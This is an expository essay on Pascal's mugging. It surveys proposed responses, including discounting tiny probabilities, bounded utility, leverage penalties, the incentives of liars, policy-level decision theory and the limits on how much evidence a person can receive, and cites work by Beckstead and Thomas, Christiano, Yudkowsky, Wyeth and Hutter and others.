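In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had devised the St. Petersburg game, suggested neglecting cases with a very small probability. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. You set every probability below some threshold to zero and then maximize expected utility as usual. You can still believe that the stranger's story has a probability of 10^-301 and that 3^^^^3 deaths would be 3^^^^3 times as bad as one, but the story has no effect on what you do.

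The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider the usual form of this rule "fatally flawed", because its result depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a quadrillion, and someone offers you ten happy years for certain, with small details of those years settled by 60 coin tosses. If "ten happy years" counts as a single outcome, its probability is 1 and the offer is excellent. If each version of the ten years counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of about one in 10^18, so the rule ignores them all and the offer looks worthless. When a quantity can vary continuously, every exact value may have a probability of zero, so the rule would ignore every value.

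Their fix, which they call tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the lower tail if the probability of doing that badly or worse is below the threshold, and in the upper tail if the probability of doing that well or better is below it. You compare options by their expected value outside the tails, and use the tails only to break ties. Dividing ten happy years into many slightly different versions now makes almost no difference, because the versions stay next to one another in the ranking.

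Tail discounting also stops the sums from diverging, because the outcomes outside the tails all lie between two finite values. It lets you refuse the stranger as long as the combined probability of all comparably terrible outcomes is below the threshold. Above the threshold, the stakes still count without limit. If the threshold is one in a quadrillion and you give the stranger's story one chance in 100 trillion, you would still have to pay if the stranger threatened enough people.

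Another problem with ignoring tiny probabilities is that your preference can reverse when the choice itself depends on chance. Suppose your threshold is one in a million, and you can either save one person for certain or take a two-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people. The long shot is above the threshold and saves about 2,000 people in expectation, so you prefer it (under tail discounting too, though by a smaller margin). Now suppose you will get this choice only if a card drawn from a full deck is a heart, and you must commit before the draw. The long shot's overall chance is then one in two million, so you ignore it and commit to saving one person, although you know that you would want the long shot if a heart came up and that otherwise your choice makes no difference. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, called reversals of this kind "pretty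 bizarre" and thought that bounding utility was much more appealing.

*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a working paper in which the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that someone can discount small probabilities, and so escape Pascal's mugging, and still have reason to give priority to the far future. People sometimes hope that ignoring small probabilities would defeat the argument for that priority too.

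### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas introduce their paradox with a deathbed story. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years at 0.999^2, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 with each new offer.

| Trades accepted | Years of life | Probability that the ticket works |
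|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1.9 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks worth taking because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, but after 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive, and that each of these properties is unattractive. For any sure payoff and any probability above zero, however small, a reckless ranking puts some enormous payoff at that probability ahead of the sure one. On a timid ranking, a slight reduction in probability is sometimes never worth it, however much larger the payoff becomes. A non-transitive ranking can put A above B and B above C without putting A above C. A ranking that is transitive and never timid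 must be reckless, because a large enough increase in payoff always justifies a slightly lower probability, and repeating such trades leads from certainty to any probability above zero.

Expected-utility theory is reckless with an unbounded utility function and timid with a bounded one. Take U(N) = N/(N + c) again, with N now counting years of life and c equal to 1,000 years. You accept the first six trades, which leave you with a 0.994 probability of living a million years. You refuse the seventh because a million years already has a utility of 0.999001, and 0.999 times the utility of any longer life is less than 0.999. You would not accept another 0.1% reduction in probability for any number of years, even 3^^^3.

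This seems quite sensible as advice to a dying person, but less attractive when other people's lives are at stake. Beckstead and Thomas consider a plan with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people. A first change raises the 1,000 to 10,000, but gives each success a 1% chance of saving only 999. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change saves ten times as many people in 99% of successes and one person fewer in the rest. After a thousand changes, the plan saves 10^1,003 people with a probability of 0.099 and nobody otherwise. Some timid views do not rank this above the original plan, so they must reject at least one of the changes.

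They especially doubt that harm has a limit. Extra years of happiness might become less valuable as they accumulate, but an additional year of misery does not seem any less bad because many others came before it. The stranger threatens harm, so defeating his threat by bounding utility would require a bound on harm, which they find harder to accept than a bound on happiness.

Even someone convinced that utility is bounded may not escape the problem. Many philosophers think we should also handle uncertainty between moral theories by expected utility, weighting each theory by our confidence in it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that on this approach, anyone who gives recklessness any credence must act recklessly. If you are 99.9% sure that the disutility of deaths has a limit, you still multiply 3^^^^3 deaths by the other 0.1%. That multiplication makes sense only if there is an exchange rate between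 utility in a bounded moral universe and utility in an unbounded one, which a commenter on Mennen's follow-up doubted.

### Distant galaxies and the ancient Indus Valley

A bound on total value also makes local choices depend on what happens in distant places and times. If distant galaxies already contain 999,999c happy people, saving someone here is worth a trillionth of what it would be worth in an empty universe. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that ending extreme poverty could become trivial because a lot of good happened long ago in places we cannot affect.

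Mennen replied to an argument of this type that remote facts do sometimes matter. Suppose Alice and Bob are both in danger, you can save only one, and a copy of Alice has just left for another planet. He would count that as a reason to save Bob, who has no copy. This example shows that value need not simply add up across the universe, but it gives little reason to discount a stranger's life because unrelated strangers are happy in another galaxy.

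If dependence on remote facts is unacceptable, it seems to follow that we should accept recklessness, which many philosophers call fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 with a chain of trades and what he called the Indology argument. Suppose you prefer a sure good to any long shot and are deeply uncertain how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If that uncertainty is wide enough, adding this value to both options can make the long shot at least as likely as the sure good to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some. Almost everyone agrees that such an option is better. Yet if you learned the true amount, whatever it was, you would prefer the sure good again. Opponents of fanaticism must therefore reject a choice they know they would endorse if they knew more.

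In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) finds neither argument persuasive. The argument from distant galaxies depends on separability, the principle that adding the same far-off prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell uses a version of the St. Petersburg game to show that separability conflicts with fanaticism.

If a coin first lands heads on toss n, lottery W creates 2^n happy people. If a second, bonus coin lands heads, lottery X creates one person and lottery Y creates twice as many people as W, minus one. If the bonus coin lands tails, the outcomes of X and Y are swapped.

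| | Bonus heads, n = 1 | Bonus heads, n = 2 | Bonus heads, n = 3 | Bonus tails, n = 1 | Bonus tails, n = 2 | Bonus tails, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X creates one person with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, seven with probability 1/8, and so on. W creates two, four and eight people with the same probabilities, so W is better than X, and it is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, W here together with W in a distant galaxy is better than X here together with Y there. But X and Y together always create twice as many people as W, which is what two copies of W create, so the pair of W lotteries would have to be better than itself.

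So fanatics cannot use the unrestricted principle against their opponents. They can restrict it to prospects with finitely many outcomes, which is all the example of the distant galaxies requires. Russell grants that such restricted principles can be used to rebuild both arguments, and he does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. But the restriction is a serious concession for someone who uses the universal prior, because that prior always gives weight to infinitely many hypotheses.

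### When a lottery is better than itself

Christiano reaches a similar contradiction without assuming that utilities exist as numbers. He assumes only that there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before, meaning that a coin toss between it and nothing is better than having the previous outcome for certain.

For example, suppose the possible outcomes are saving 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on people. A lottery saves nobody with probability 1/2, one person with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, nine with probability 1/16, and so on. Suppose we replace each result with a coin toss between saving nobody and the next result up. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery ought to be better. But its chance of saving one person is half of 1/2, its chance of saving three is half of 1/4, and its chance of saving nine is half of 1/8. These are the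 same chances as in the original lottery, which contradicts the conclusion that the new one is better.

The contradiction gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery saves one person with probability 1/2, kills three with probability 1/4, saves nine with probability 1/8, kills 27 with probability 1/16, and continues in this way. In expected lives, the terms are

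+1/2 − 3/4 + 9/8 − 27/16 + 81/32 − ...

If we group the first term with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is negative. The lottery is then a mixture of bad gambles, so it should be worse than nothing happening. But it should also be better than nothing happening, because the first term is positive on its own, and so is every pair if we group the second term with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. To avoid the contradiction, someone with unbounded utilities has to say that a mixture of gambles can be bad even though every gamble in it is good, or the reverse.

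Christiano thought the easiest solution was to give up unbounded utilities, but admitted that we may not be free to reject a description of our own preferences. A commenter quoted Yudkowsky's earlier protest, "The utility function is not up for grabs." For those who agree with Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested no longer basing decisions on probabilities and developing another way to choose under uncertainty.

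Several commenters preferred to restrict the lotteries. Unbounded utilities cause no trouble if extreme outcomes are improbable enough for every expected utility to converge, and the combined complexity and leverage penalties are meant to ensure this. Christiano doubted that a leverage penalty could help with the value of whole universes. If one decision could affect 3^^^3 people, there could also be 3^^^3 people making closely related decisions about whether to eat a sandwich, and the stakes of those decisions would be just as large. He also doubted that anyone could consistently consider only finitely many outcomes. A child may go on to face any of infinitely many decisions, so the child's parents already face infinitely many possible outcomes.

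He worried less about utilities that are very large but bounded. If some route to an outcome worth 3^^^3 exists, he thought, the best way to find it is probably to stay sane, keep your options open and work out what is going on. This helps with the problem of a high bound because it lets an agent care about remote possibilities without obeying whoever mentions one. But it works only if keeping the five dollars and thinking carefully is more likely to lead to the vast outcome than giving the stranger the money.

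### Utility functions for an agent with a universal prior

Recent work on AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, also arrives at a bound, but for a different reason. AIXI originally maximized a stream of rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let it maximize any continuous utility function over its whole history of actions and perceptions, while still weighting each hypothesis by 2^-K. Continuity means that if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close.

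They require continuity because without it there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at time t. The agent should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step always increases the reward. That utility function never exceeds 1, so a bound alone does not guarantee that a best policy exists.

Wyeth and Hutter do not discuss Pascal's mugging, but their continuity condition excludes the unbounded utility functions in de Blanc's theorem. The agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, so if utility were unbounded, at least one branch at each step would still have unbounded utility. Following those branches would give an infinite history with unbounded utilities arbitrarily close to it, which continuity forbids. Every continuous utility function in this setting is therefore bounded, but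 the mathematics does not determine how high the bound should be.

Some programs stop producing perceptions, so the probabilities of all the possible next perceptions can add up to less than 1. One interpretation is that the shortfall is the agent's chance of dying, which means that histories that stop need utilities of their own. Wyeth and Hutter instead propose treating the shortfall as complete ignorance, and they study a rule that assumes the worst about what happens with the missing probability. They do not think ignorance alone justifies such pessimism. The rule also requires a limit on how bad outcomes can be, because without one, any missing probability would make every policy infinitely bad.

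## The case for treating the threat as a message from someone who gains by lying

The repairs described so far change the prior, the utility function or the decision rule. Another response keeps all three and considers who is making the threat. The figure of 3^^^^3 victims comes only from a stranger who wants five dollars, and he could have named it just as easily if he had no powers.

### What paying would change

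The threat combines three claims: that a vast number of simulated people exist or will exist, that the stranger can kill them, and that what he does to them depends on whether you pay. Only the third links their fate to your choice. You could be certain of the first two and still have no reason to pay, because he might intend to kill them, or to spare them, whatever you do.

If N is the number of people, the expected number of lives that paying saves is

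N × [P(deaths if you refuse) − P(deaths if you pay)]

If a life is again worth a million times as much as five dollars, you should pay when doing so saves more than a millionth of a life on average. With an ordinary robber, N is 1. If he has a 5% chance of shooting you when you refuse and a 1% chance when you pay, you should pay, because paying lowers the risk by 4 percentage points. With a million hostages, you should pay if it lowers their risk of death by more than one in a trillion.

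With 3^^^^3 people, the threshold is again 1/(1,000,000 × 3^^^^3). The two probabilities would have to agree to an astronomical number of decimal places to differ by so little, so in practice only the sign of the difference matters.

It helps to separate the stranger's power from his intentions. Let e be the probability that he can really kill these people. If he can, let a be the probability that he will kill them only if you refuse, and b the probability that he will kill them only if you pay. The difference is then

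e × (a − b)

Beings who would kill in either case, or in neither, don't affect the comparison. The ordinary liar, who has no powers and kills nobody, doesn't affect it either. The more common such liars are, the smaller e is, but only a being who has the powers and does the opposite of what he says can offset an honest speaker.

### Whether the two probabilities cancel

Several commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* thought the possibility that paying saves the people and the possibility that paying gets them killed cancel out. One wrote that the stranger might kill them even if you pay and might spare them even if you don't. Another pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause a catastrophe in a world outside ours. It could just as well prevent one, and nobody hesitates to type it.

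Yudkowsky replied that an artificial reasoner would calculate the two probabilities without wanting them to be equal, so we could not rely on them to match as closely as they would need to. Description length gives no reason to expect an exact match either. Suppose the shortest program in which the stranger kills if you refuse is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest in which he kills if you pay is 1,001. The second program has half the weight of the first, so it cancels only half of the first program's weight. Even if the two programs were the same length, the universal prior also counts every longer program for each story, and those totals would have to match too.

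One commenter argued that the reversed hypothesis is exactly as complex as the original and is supported by the same evidence. This is plausible in the keyboard case, but the stranger's words are evidence. Other commenters pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that there is no obvious reason to torture people only if somebody does pay.

It is fair to object that this experience comes from human beings, and that a being from outside the Matrix might not behave like one. A human who falsely claims to be such a being has also already shown that he lies. A defender of the threat answered that the link between words and actions should be weaker for a wider class of beings, but probably not zero. Even a very weak link is enough, because if a is 0.500001 and b is 0.499999, a story of 1,000 bits still gives a difference of about 2 × 10^-307, far above the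 threshold.

The link could also be reversed. One commenter thought a genuine mugging would most plausibly be a test of whether simulated people calculate expected utility coherently, and that the testers would shut down any simulation that failed. The commenter did not say which answer would fail.

A reversed link would not solve Yudkowsky's problem. When another commenter suggested that the difference might be negative, he answered, "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." A reasoner that thought paying was very slightly more dangerous than refusing would keep its five dollars, but it would also let the Earth be destroyed if paying were the only way to save it.

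Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a more careful form of cancellation, modeled on the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager. They extend Bostrom's dialogue by adding a passer-by, who asks how likely it is that somebody else in the alley will give Pascal the promised reward precisely because he refused the Mugger. The Mugger cannot show that this is less likely than his own offer. Expected utility depends on what happens whether Pascal accepts or refuses, and the Mugger's trick is to draw attention to remote possibilities on only one side.

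Pascal sets aside possibilities that would overturn his whole picture of how the world works when he can find equally remote ones that favor the opposite choice. He still takes other small probabilities into account. He counts the slight climate risk from driving his car, because a drive is more likely to do harm than good, and he steps back from the Mugger, because distance lowers his chance of being knocked out at every moment.

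This account seems sensible for the keyboard, but applied to the threat, it requires the stranger's word to count for nothing. Hiller and Hasan grant that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but think Pascal has no reason, given what he knows, to assign either side a greater total. However, lacking a reason to think one total is larger doesn't give him a reason to think they agree to within one part in 3^^^^3. Their passer-by concedes that if the totals did differ, Pascal should perhaps accept.

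### What a liar's number is worth as evidence

Hiller and Hasan also argue that a being with such vast powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, whereas a man without powers might well want it. The demand is therefore more probable if the Mugger has no powers, so hearing it should make Pascal less confident that the Mugger has them.

Even a being with real powers would have a reason to exaggerate. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* suggested that the mugger might as well multiply the number of victims by ten or a hundred and ask for six or ten dollars. The commenter argued that the number becomes irrelevant once it is too large for the listener to check.

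An example shows how far this reduces the threat. Suppose that one stranger in 2^1000 has the powers and means what he says, while one in a million is a liar with a similar story. Large numbers cost liars nothing, so half of them name 3^^^^3 and only 1% name 1,000. Honest speakers name each of these numbers a tenth of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of honesty, about 9 × 10^-296, by the likelihood ratio for the number:

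| Number named | Share of liars who name it | Share of honest speakers who name it | Odds that the speaker is honest | Expected deaths if he kills only when refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | about 9 × 10^-295 | about 9 × 10^-292 |
| 3^^^^3 | 50% | 10% | about 2 × 10^-296 | practically 3^^^^3 |

Naming the larger number makes the speaker 50 times less credible. The listener is right to apply this penalty, but dividing 3^^^^3 by 50 makes no noticeable difference.

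More liars would not help much. Whatever the share of liars,

P(honest | names N) = P(honest and names N) / P(names N) ≥ P(honest and names N)

because the probability of hearing N cannot be more than 1. If every other stranger on Earth told this lie, the probability of honesty would still be about 9 × 10^-303. Liars can therefore justify refusal only if honest speakers with the necessary power would almost never name so large a number.

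The probability of an honest threat might fall as fast as N grows. Bostrom's Pascal already trusts a promise of money less as the sum grows, and Baumann noted in *Counting on numbers* (2009) that the Mugger does not object. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* reads Baumann as proposing that the chance of honesty should fall as the promised utility rises. It objects that the Mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount, so Pascal's belief should depend on whether the Mugger has the magic, not on how much he promises.

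Baumann's idea works well for ordinary crimes. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* said he would worry if someone threatened to kill another person unless he paid $5,000. He would worry very slightly less about a threat to kill 10 people, about ten times less about 1,000, and not at all about a million. This is reasonable, because hardly any blackmailer could kill a million people. But someone who can already run simulations of any size only has to type a different number, which adds very few bits to his story.

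Yudkowsky told the commenter that he was willing to consider much smaller probabilities but could not get them from Solomonoff's method. He compared the case with that of the early nuclear physicists, who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and could not assume this was improbable just because it would kill so many people. The comparison is imperfect because the physicists were not dealing with someone who could gain by frightening them. But the example of the liars already allows for the stranger's motive, and it still leaves a probability that is too high.

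Hiller and Hasan show how hard it is to find a suitable formula. Their Pascal first says that the Mugger would deliver x days of bliss with a probability of

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

As x grows, the probability that the Mugger will keep a promise of x days falls roughly in inverse proportion to x. If the probability that he promises exactly x days is 1/2^x, Pascal's expected gain is a few billionths of a day. Then the Mugger's boss arrives, and the Mugger announces that for any promise of x days, 2^x colleagues are silently making the same promise. The extra promises cancel the 1/2^x, so the terms in the sum for Pascal's expected gain approach a millionth of a day each instead of shrinking to zero, and the sum diverges. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion that the Mugger is serious about these colleagues, but dividing a divergent sum by 1,000 quadrillion does not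 make it finite.

Pascal could replace x with 2^x in his formula, which would make the expected gain tiny again. The Mugger objects that the new formula is ad hoc, since Pascal would adopt it only to avoid paying. The objection seems right, and a new boss with more colleagues could defeat the new formula anyway.

### Choosing a policy instead of an action

In 2017, the rationality writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it is a mistake to consider each stranger's offer separately. His example was an offer to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. He would not pay, yet he thought the probability that the stranger had the power to do this was much higher than five in a googolplex. These positions seem contradictory for someone who maximizes expected utility. Yudkowsky's leverage penalty removes the contradiction by lowering the probability, but Mowshowitz called that "a crude hack" and changed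 the decision rule instead.

He relied on functional decision theory, in which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it operates and everywhere other people predict it. Robbers carry guns because people give money to robbers who have them, and they would carry bananas if that also worked. Similarly, a policy of paying anyone who claims to run the Matrix would lead more people to claim that they do.

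His policy treats a claim about 3^^^3 people and a claim about 3^^^^3 people alike if the only support for the number is that somebody said it. His reason was that anyone could control a person who responded to the difference, not that the larger claim is so much less probable. If you can check the numbers and the evidence shows that a donation would save 20,000 birds instead of 2,000, you should care much more about it, but a number that someone made up for a pamphlet deserves little weight. He would pay a stranger who first tore open the sky, because nobody would go to that much trouble to cheat him out of five dollars.

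One critic doubted that a policy of paying would attract many false threats, because hardly anyone tries this in real life and few people would discover that it worked on you. Mowshowitz thought there was at least a one in ten chance that someone would try it on him within the year, mostly for fun. The critic added that if you really valued 3^^^3 lives in proportion to their number, you would go on paying the liars, and when your money ran out you would look for more.

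A more fundamental objection is that the policy's benefits are much too small. Suppose that refusing every such demand saves you from a million frauds at five dollars each, which is worth one life on the assumption used here. That benefit must be weighed against e × (a − b) × 3^^^^3 lives, which is practically 3^^^^3 for any value of e that the universal prior could give. Even saving everyone now on Earth would be negligible by comparison. The harm of encouraging liars by paying them is also too small to matter, unless some other argument has already made the stranger's story vastly improbable.

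A commenter in 2007 suggested a version of the argument that counts the costs and benefits in the same units. If you respond to every false threat, you may be unable to respond to a real one. This supports saving your money for the most credible stranger, but not refusing them all.

Mowshowitz answered that his reasons also apply beyond our world, because his decision is linked to the decisions of everyone who reasons similarly, including people in other simulated worlds and the beings who run the simulations. If the ancestors of those beings had spent their time extorting money from one another with false threats, the simulations would probably never have been built. The stakes of refusing are therefore vast too. He also argued that the simulated worlds cannot all receive genuine offers, and that before any stranger appears, people can reasonably expect to gain at most about one life each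 from such offers.

The link to other worlds puts vast numbers on both sides, but it does not show which side is larger. That depends on how often honest and lying strangers appear across all those worlds, a comparison Mennen likened to summing 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + .... A limit of one life per person would settle the question, but it is close to the leverage penalty, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that applying Bayes' rule properly often gives something similar.

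He also answered that he chose his policy before meeting any stranger, when he gave almost no weight to genuine offers that come without evidence. When somebody actually makes the claim, its probability in his mind jumps by far more than the rules of probability allow. He accepted this inconsistency as a consequence of limited computing power and kept the policy. Sensible people may well think this way, but the answer does not help an ideal reasoner with the universal prior. For such a reasoner, genuine offers were never that improbable, and a policy of refusing would have looked disastrous from the start.

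The policy argument becomes much stronger if the bound on utility is low enough, because the annoyance of a single extra fraud then outweighs the 1,000-bit threat. But such a bound already makes the threat worth less than five dollars without the policy, so the argument matters only when the stakes are large but not astronomical.

### The price of a pint and the choice of a shop

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) describes stakes of that kind. A mugger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will end humanity. According to the mugger, the only company close to a vaccine also runs a brewery and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so the descendant can save humanity by buying the mugger a pint of its beer.

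Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and his pint a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, for a joint probability of one in a quadrillion. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, there will be about ten quadrillion future lives, so buying the pint saves an expected ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway. The mugger answers that this still leaves a tenth of a life. With 20,000 days in a lifetime, that is 2,000 days (the mugger says 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

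Here the incentive to lie can change the decision, because the mugger cannot increase the number of victims as he pleases. A tenth of a life is worth 100,000 times as much as five dollars. If Pascal's habit of buying pints for people who tell such stories attracted 100,000 times as many liars, and his probability of one in a quadrillion reflects how rarely the stories are true, the expected benefit would fall to about the price of the drink. Anyone can easily tell this story in a pub, so a rule against paying for it makes sense. The same increase in liars would not weaken the case for paying a stranger who threatens 3^^^^3 people.

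But Balfour then gives a version of the problem without a liar. The mugger warns Pascal that the future of humanity will now mug him at every waking moment. For example, Pascal has to choose between two grocery shops. The road to one passes an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy about to conclude a treaty that reduces the risk of nuclear war. Pascal answers with a story in favour of that shop. It has calming blue packaging and its rival has bright orange, so if his custom keeps it open, some future leader who shops there may be a little less likely to make a rash decision.

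Pascal wants to treat the two risks as equal and choose the shop he prefers. The mugger replies that the stories need not be equally plausible, and that a tiny difference in probability is enough to decide. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference of one in 10^22 would outweigh saving five dollars on groceries.

Hiller and Hasan say their reply answers Balfour only where the tiny risks have counterparts on the other side, and they believe at least some of his risks do. The two shops look like a good case for them, since Pascal has no idea which choice is more dangerous and nobody has told him anything that favors either. But if his probabilities do differ slightly, neither the incentives of liars nor a policy of refusing them can help, because nobody gains by sending him to the wrong shop.

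## Whether evidence could ever show that someone holds such power

So far the stranger has offered little but his word. Any prior that falls with the number of people at stake raises the question of whether even overwhelming evidence of his power could convince someone. A prior that no evidence could overcome would keep you from paying a liar, but also from helping 3^^^^3 people who really were in danger.

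Evidence can overcome the complexity penalty. A story of 1,000 bits needs about 1,000 bits of evidence, and a larger number of victims adds only the few bits needed to describe that number. Penalties on size are much harder to overcome. *Pascal's Muggle* takes its title from this difficulty, after the people without magic in J. K. Rowling's *Harry Potter* novels, who mostly fail to notice magic.

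### A hole in the sky and a theory of dark energy

In the essay's main dialogue, the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The listener thinks the chance of being able to help that many people is about one in a googolplex, and refuses. The stranger's shabby clothes then turn into black robes, and a gap opens in the sky. Through it, the listener sees an image of the stranger at a keyboard, with a green button that will save the lives. People in the next street are screaming, so they evidently see it too. The stranger suggests he could also rearrange the planets and wait for observatories to confirm it.

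The listener accepts the portal as good evidence that the stranger runs our world, but still refuses. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes about 3.3 googol bits of evidence, more than any human experience contains. It is also far more probable that the listener's neurons have rearranged themselves by accident to fake the whole scene than that the stranger is telling the truth about the lives. So the listener remains certain that the stranger is lying about them.

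A few days later, a colleague at the physics institute where the listener works brings in some simple equations that explain dark energy and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The listener calculates that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations that support about a googolplex people. We could prevent those people from ever existing by destroying ourselves. The listener rejects the equations because they would put us in a position to affect so many lives.

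The colleague wonders whether her own actions might balance out and have no effect on the future. The listener replies that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so each person's share of the influence can hardly be below one in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion removes 13 zeros from a number that has a googol of them.

This example is more troubling than the portal, because nobody is asking for money and the evidence is ordinary science. A defender of the leverage penalty can partly answer that the penalty applies to our control over those lives, not to the equations. The physicists could accept the equations if they also concluded that humanity is certain to die out before using them, or that they are not living on early Earth. But no telescope observations support either conclusion, and under this prior the physicists would have to accept one of them however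 strong the evidence against it became.

A similar objection, involving physics we already accept, applies to a strong penalty on the amount of computation a hypothesis requires. If simulating 10^80 atoms with quantum mechanics lowers the prior by around 10^80 bits, then anyone would need around 10^80 bits of evidence to believe that quantum mechanics holds exactly throughout the universe.

### The most that a lifetime of evidence could show

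Yudkowsky estimates that no evidence a person could receive in a century would have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26) to 1, "at the absurdly most". He assumes that the brain takes in one megabit per second and each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong.

A century has about 3.16 × 10^9 seconds, which makes 3.16 × 10^15 bits. Even a hypothesis that rules out a particular bit has to give it a probability of 10^-12, because an error could have produced it. Each bit can therefore favor one hypothesis over another by at most about 10^12 to 1, and the ratio for the whole century is at most

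(10^12)^(3.16 × 10^15) ≈ 10^(3.8 × 10^16)

The exponent is about 2.6 billion times smaller than the one Yudkowsky states. He offered his figure as a generous upper limit, so it isn't wrong, but his assumptions support a much lower limit of about 1.3 × 10^17 bits of evidence.

| Lives at stake (N) | Evidence that brings a prior of 1/N to even odds | Shortest time to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^80 | 266 bits | about 7 millionths of a second |
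| 3^^4 | 1.2 × 10^13 bits | about three and a half days |
| a googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 bits | about 3 × 10^85 years |
| 3^^5 | a number of bits with 3.6 trillion digits | a number of years with about as many digits |

With perfect evidence, a person could in principle come to believe that someone controls 3^^4 lives, but not a googolplex of lives. They also could not come to believe that quantum mechanics holds exactly for the whole universe. If each particle requires one bit, the ceiling allows for about 1.3 × 10^17 particles, roughly the number of atoms in 2.5 millionths of a gram of carbon.

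The commenter who distinguished bits of data from bits of evidence also pointed out that probability theory sets no such ceiling. You can assign a probability of 1/3^^^3 to ever seeing a blue hole in the sky, and if you then saw one, that observation alone could convince you.

This is correct as mathematics, but it requires you to be certain, to within one part in 3^^^3, that no hallucination or practical joke could produce the sight. The universal prior does not allow such certainty. A program can print any stream of D bits by listing them, which takes at most about D + 2 log D bits plus a constant. Every stream therefore has a probability of at least about 2^-(D + 2 log D), so evidence cannot multiply the probability of any hypothesis by more than about 2^(D + 2 log D). For a century of data, this limit is about 10^(9.5 × 10^14), which is even lower than the limit from error rates. Adding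 a leverage penalty barely changes the limit from the universal prior, because a program that only lists bits gives you no power over anyone's life.

However, evidence could overcome the smaller penalty that UDASSA assigns to the person who was asked. Picking out that person takes about 500 bits and the story takes 1,000, so 1,500 bits of evidence would be enough. But if every victim counts equally, the penalty is so small that paying would be worthwhile even before any portal opens.

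### Unlikely claims and fishy ones

Real evidence usually falls far short of these ceilings, but it can still be very strong. Mark Xu points out that perhaps one person in a million has his name, yet someone who hears him say it would probably bet at 20 to 1 that it is the name on his driver's license. His introduction therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million to 1.

In the discussion of Xu's post, one reader said he would be more suspicious if Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. He distinguished unlikely claims from fishy ones. Both start with a low probability, but a fishy claim has rival explanations, such as a joke, that predict the same words. Another reader supposed that one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfectly forged license. In that case, inspecting licenses could never make you more than 99.9% sure of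 anyone's name.

The portal also has rival explanations of this kind. If one person in a trillion hallucinates such a scene, including the screams, then seeing it favors the stranger's story by at most about a trillion to one, unless it contains something that a hallucination could not supply. The amount of detail doesn't raise this limit, because hallucinations can be detailed.

Someone who takes this kind of doubt too far becomes a Muggle even when no enormous numbers are involved. Yudkowsky describes a person who puts the chance that they can do something important at one in a million, then dismisses all the evidence that they can because deluded people also think they have evidence. This person questions the evidence but never the small prior. Yudkowsky recommends examining both equally.

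### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky's first reply to his own dialogue is that the listener can keep the tiny prior and still pay. Suppose the prior is 1/N and the portal has a likelihood ratio of L. Bayes' rule then gives an expected number of lives saved of

N × L / (N + L − 1)

If N is much larger than L, this is close to L. For a portal with a ratio of a billion to one:

| Lives offered (N) | Probability after the portal opens | Expected lives saved |
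|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999999 | about 1,000 |
| 10^9 | 0.5 | 500 million |
| 10^12 | about 0.001 | 999 million |
| 3^^^3 | 10^9 / 3^^^3 | 1 billion |

The listener now hands over the five dollars but says that the stranger is almost certainly lying. This is much more sensible than ignoring a hole in the sky, though Yudkowsky found the reasoning "a bit suspicious" and was uneasy about someone paying while claiming to believe so little.

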